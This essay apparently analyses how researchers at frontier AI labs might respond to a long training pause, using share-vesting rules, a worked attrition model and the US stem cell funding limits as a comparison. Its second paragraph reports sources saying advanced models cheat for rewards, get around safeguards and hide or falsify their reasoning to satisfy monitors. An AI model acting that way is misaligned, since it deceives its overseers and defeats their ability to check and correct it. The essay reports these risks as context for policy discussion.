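By November some employees were asking for more than was in the letter. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

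They gave technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and this cheating can include getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

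Stopping training would change capabilities researchers' work more than stopping releases would. If a lab only stopped releasing models, researchers could keep building more powerful ones and would be among the few people able to use them, though the company would lose sales and its shares might eventually lose value. Capabilities researchers would have to do something else if the lab stopped training. Employees who want all training to stop would presumably stay at a lab that did so, and they have a reason to leave one that refuses.

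Mills's report can't establish how many staff were alarmed. The sources were anonymous, and some of them worked outside the two companies. Two dozen people are also a tiny fraction of the staff, and those who were alarmed had more reason to talk to a journalist than those who were happy to train the next model.

Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

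Some senior people had said much the same in public. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

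## What a long pause by one lab would change

Anthropic's six-week delay gave its researchers little reason to leave, because they knew roughly when training would resume and could prepare for it. In a year-long unilateral pause, they would lose access to the most advanced work, and their shares might fall in value. They might not know when training would restart, and rivals would have plenty of time to recruit them.

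### Access to the most advanced work

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay affected only an unreleased generation of models and left the current ones available. A lab could also keep its existing models running through a much longer pause, but they would soon be out of date. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind the American frontier. If every other lab kept its pace, a lab in the lead that paused for a year would end up five or six months behind the Chinese labs and further behind its American rivals.

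Capabilities researchers would have a reason to leave from the start, and it would grow stronger each month. *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites a survey of more than 15,000 people in which the main reasons for moving abroad were better career prospects and the excellence of the institution. A paused lab would gradually offer them less of both. Some would stay, since another large study found that researchers were less likely to move if they had recently won competitive funding or had children in high school.

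Safety researchers might be better off at first, since they could use computing power that the lab no longer needed for training. But their research also requires new models, so after a year or so they would start to have a research reason to leave.

### Shares that hold people and shares that free them

Vesting gives researchers a direct reason to stay, because employees who resign usually lose the shares that have not yet vested and keep those that have. A restriction on sales, called a lock-up, only delays when shareholders can turn their shares into cash, so it mostly keeps them from having the money to do something else. Anthropic's lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so nobody can avoid it by resigning.

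Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Most will then need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. Under that rule, someone who made a plan on the day a lab announced a six-week pause could not sell until the pause was over.

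A year-long pause would outlast most of these restrictions. About 22% of the locked shares could become available by early May 2027, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Financial Express gives a schedule from before the offering was enlarged, in which the largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than mid-May. The seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days. If Anthropic began a year's pause in January 2027, many of its staff could sell much of their stock months before the co-founders who had ordered the pause.

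Employees who have sold their shares can afford to act on their convictions. A safety researcher could leave for independent work, or stay and argue for a longer pause without worrying about the share price. A capabilities researcher could start a company or join a rival for the work alone. Anyone who expected a long pause to lower the share price would have a reason to sell early.

A lower share price would also give researchers less reason to stay for their unvested shares. If a researcher has $10 million in shares that will vest evenly over two years, a rival would have to offer about $5 million a year to replace them. If a pause halved the share price, about $2.5 million a year would be enough. Share prices can also fall sharply without a pause, as Anthropic's did soon after its listing.

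A rich lab could make up the difference in cash. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. An extra $5 million for each of 1,000 researchers would cost $5 billion, or less than 4% of that. But he also put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those bills would be harder to pay if customers left for newer models, so generous cash pay is more realistic for a one-year pause than for a three-year one.

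### A date for resuming

A firm restart date helps a lab keep its capabilities researchers. If they know training will resume in six weeks, or even six months, they can treat the pause as time to work on another project. With an open-ended pause, they have to guess when training will resume, and each extension makes the next promised date less believable.

Safety-minded researchers could react to a fixed restart date in the opposite way, because it would mean the lab will resume whether or not it has solved the problem that made it stop. They would have more reason to trust a condition, such as a test the next model must pass, but a condition could take three months to meet or never be met. A lab that published both its conditions and an honest estimate of how long they would take to meet might lose fewer people from either group. Staff would also need to believe the reason for stopping.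 OpenAI's board never gave its employees a reason they believed when it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

### A rival with jobs to offer

A long pause would drive researchers to a rival lab only if that lab wanted to hire them. Anthropic added about 4,300 employees in 21 months, so a fast-growing lab could probably hire a few hundred researchers over a year.

Demand for researchers could fall as AI takes over more of their work. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If demand does fall, a rival might want only the few people who know how a competitor trains its best models. Fewer researchers would leave, but their departures might not do less damage, because those few would be the hardest to replace.

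Rivals would also want to hire safety researchers, but anyone who had joined the paused lab for its caution would be moving to a company that had refused to pause. If they left, independent work might suit them better. Having a rival to move to therefore matters much more for capabilities researchers.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 came because of its caution. In a normal year, 10% of each group leaves. The lab then pauses and hires nobody. Annual departures fall to 5% among the 250, because they wanted their employer to pause, and rise to 40% among the other 750.

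All these rates are assumptions. The normal rate is close to the 7% to 11% estimated for Anthropic. The 40% rate is well above the highest estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but neither of those labs had stopped training models for a year.

If people leave evenly through the year, the lab loses about 36 researchers during a six-week pause, compared with 12 in six normal weeks. In a year-long pause, it loses about 312 instead of 100. The safety-minded share of staff then rises from 25% to about 35%, even though the number of safety-minded researchers falls from 250 to about 238. After a second year at the same rates, only about half of the original staff would remain, and 46% of them would be safety-minded.

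Departures probably would not be spread so evenly over the year. Suppose the 750 leave at the normal annual rate of 10% for the first three months, while they wait to see what happens, and at an annual rate of 50% for the next nine. The lab still loses about 312 people over the year, but only about 10 in the first six weeks, slightly fewer than usual. A lab could get through a short pause without unusual losses and still lose almost a third of its researchers in a long one.

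The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Departures in a year | Safety-minded share of those who remain |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100 | 25% |
| Pause, with the original assumptions | About 312 | 35% |
| The other researchers leave at 20% | About 162 | 28% |
| The other researchers leave at 60% | About 462 | 44% |
| Half the lab came for its caution | 225 | 61% |
| Safety-minded researchers leave at 15% | About 337 | 32% |

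The result depends mostly on how the other researchers behave. Even if all 250 safety-minded researchers stayed, the lab would lose only 25 fewer people than in a normal year. If the departure rate among the other 750 rose by just over three percentage points, it would offset that difference.

New recruits could make up for a moderate loss. If the lab hired 100 people during the year, its headcount would hold steady as long as no more than about 12% of the other researchers left. With 200 recruits, 25% could leave. If 40% left, the lab would need 312 recruits, more than its caution had ever attracted. Most of them would have to be people who favored a halt, since few capabilities researchers would join a lab that had stopped training. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had only about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence before the departures of 2024. The labs may employ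 many more now, but 312 would still be a lot to hire in a year.

### Which researchers the lab needs

If the lab did find 312 safety-minded recruits, its headcount would return to 1,000 and safety-minded researchers would make up 55% of it. But it would have only 450 other researchers, down from 750. Whether that is a serious loss depends on what the lab plans to do next.

A lab that never intended to build another frontier model could manage without many of its researchers, though it would still need people to study its existing models, guard them against theft and keep its products running. A lab that planned to resume would also need people who know how to train the next model. Written records and AI assistants would preserve some of that knowledge, but a team that had lost 40% of its members and fallen a year behind would struggle to catch up.

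Capabilities researchers know how the systems work and where they fail, so they can also do much of the practical safety work that might justify a pause. Anthropic used some of them this way during its delay. If these researchers left early in a pause, the safety work would slow, and the pause might have to last longer.

Departures could also make the world outside the lab more dangerous. In the example, the pause causes about 225 extra departures among the 750. If most of those people joined rivals that were still training models, they would take their knowledge with them and speed up the development that the pause was supposed to slow. If they went into other industries, the paused lab would lose the same number of people, but its rivals would not speed up.

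### Stem cell research after 2001

No frontier lab has paused for a year, so evidence about how researchers react to long restrictions has to come from other fields. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists usually obtain by destroying an embryo, to cell lines that already existed. By late 2006 only 21 lines qualified, and researchers had found serious abnormalities in some of them as they aged. Scientists who relied on federal money therefore had to keep using old lines while others worked with new ones, rather like researchers at a paused lab.

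They also had other places to work. Other countries had looser rules, and in November 2004 California's voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years.

Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutions in autumn 2005. He contacted 1,033 people and received 365 usable replies. In January 2006 he asked similar questions of biomedical researchers in less contentious fields and received 1,029 usable replies. Among scientists who ran their own laboratories, 34% of those in stem cell research said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of those in the other fields.

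Stem cell research was also a young field, which might explain why its scientists were more mobile. To separate this from the effect of policy, Levine compared states with different laws while controlling for age, tenure and other factors. Stem cell scientists in restrictive states rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. Those in supportive states rated it somewhat lower, but that difference could have been due to chance. His analysis explained only a modest part of the variation, so much besides policy must have affected people's plans.

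Levine's companion article, *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), covers job offers. According to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. An estimated 12% had offers both from abroad and from within the United States. California accounted for nearly 34% of the offers to stem cell scientists but 11% of those to other researchers.

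A job offer shows that another employer wants a scientist, but not whether the scientist wants to leave. One reader of the blog objected that people in fashionable fields get more offers anyway. Critics of the Californian programme thought the state would probably have led in stem cell jobs without it, according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*.

The survey suggests a much smaller effect than the 40% in the worked example. Stem cell laboratory heads were about 1.6 times as likely as others to expect to leave. If a pause raised departures among the 750 by the same proportion, from 10% to 16% a year, the lab would lose about 132 people that year instead of 312. It could replace them without an unusually large recruiting drive.

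Levine also asked laboratory heads what would matter most in a decision to move, and 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators, compared with 15% who chose state funding. This finding is less reassuring for a paused lab, because each respected researcher who leaves makes the lab less attractive to the others. Departures could therefore accelerate, an effect the worked example does not include.

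Later research that traced scientists' moves through the addresses on their papers found no clear rise in departures abroad after the federal limits. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* reports that overall research activity held up, although work on creating new cell lines fell. From about 2007, output grew in the states that funded the field early and declined in those that offered no funding. Furman, Murray and Stern found that the federal policy's effect weakened in later years, and that publications written with foreign colleagues did not decline in the long term.

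Some scientists seem to have worked around the limits without moving. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* presents evidence that Americans who created new cell lines collaborated with partners in more permissive countries, though its sample for this type of work was only 37. A capabilities researcher at a paused lab would not have this option, because frontier labs guard their methods and none is likely to let a competitor's employee help train its next model.

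The comparison fails in other ways too. The government imposed the stem cell limits on scientists who mostly wanted to do the research, whereas some of a cautious lab's staff would welcome a pause. Levine surveyed people already in the field, so his results can't show whether restraint attracts anyone. He also surveyed only scientists still working in the United States four years after the policy began, so he missed anyone who had already emigrated. Many of those who remained had tenure, which made them less likely to move, and none risked losing millions of dollars in shares because of the policy. Those with private or state money could continue the restricted work, whereas capabilities researchers at a lab that halted all training would have much less to do.

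### One lab or all of them

Employees are most likely to leave a lab that pauses without warning, gives no end date or convincing reason, pays mainly in shares and has rivals that are hiring. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company does not intend to slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. His reading suggests that a unilateral pause would come as a shock to employees. Those who accepted that account would have good reason to think that pausing alone for a year would ruin the company.

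People who expect restraint to help a lab keep researchers can reply that the lab could avoid most of these conditions by publishing its evidence and preparing its staff as the forum post on employee incentives suggested. A lab that already had many safety-minded employees would start with fewer people likely to leave. The lab would also not have to pause alone for the whole year if its decision led other labs to stop. If departures followed the uneven pattern in the worked example, it would have about three months to persuade those labs before it started losing people quickly.

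A coordinated slowdown removes the main attraction of leaving, because no other leading lab can offer faster work. Shares might still fall, but so would the rivals' shares. In the worked example, if the 750 left at 15% a year instead of 40%, the lab would lose 125 people, only 25 more than normal. Some researchers would still leave for finance, other kinds of software or start-ups too small for the rules to cover.

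Researchers could also move abroad if only American labs slowed down, but they would be joining labs with much less computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. It also estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances, so slower progress at American labs would probably slow them down as well. For most researchers in California, a job in China would be a poor substitute even before they considered the language, their families and the politics.

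The form of the slowdown would also affect staff. A rule that made labs hold finished models back for longer would barely change capabilities researchers' work. A cap on the computing power used to train each model would change it more, but they could still look for ways to get better results from the same chips. That work would help keep them at their labs, but 80,000 Hours points out that such improvements would weaken the cap.

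Safety checkpoints, another option discussed by 80,000 Hours, would stop a company from making a model more powerful until it could show that the model was under control. If one lab failed and another passed, only the second could continue. Capabilities researchers at the stopped lab would then have a faster lab to move to, as they would in a unilateral pause. Safety-minded researchers might be willing to move there too, since that lab would have met a standard their own had not.
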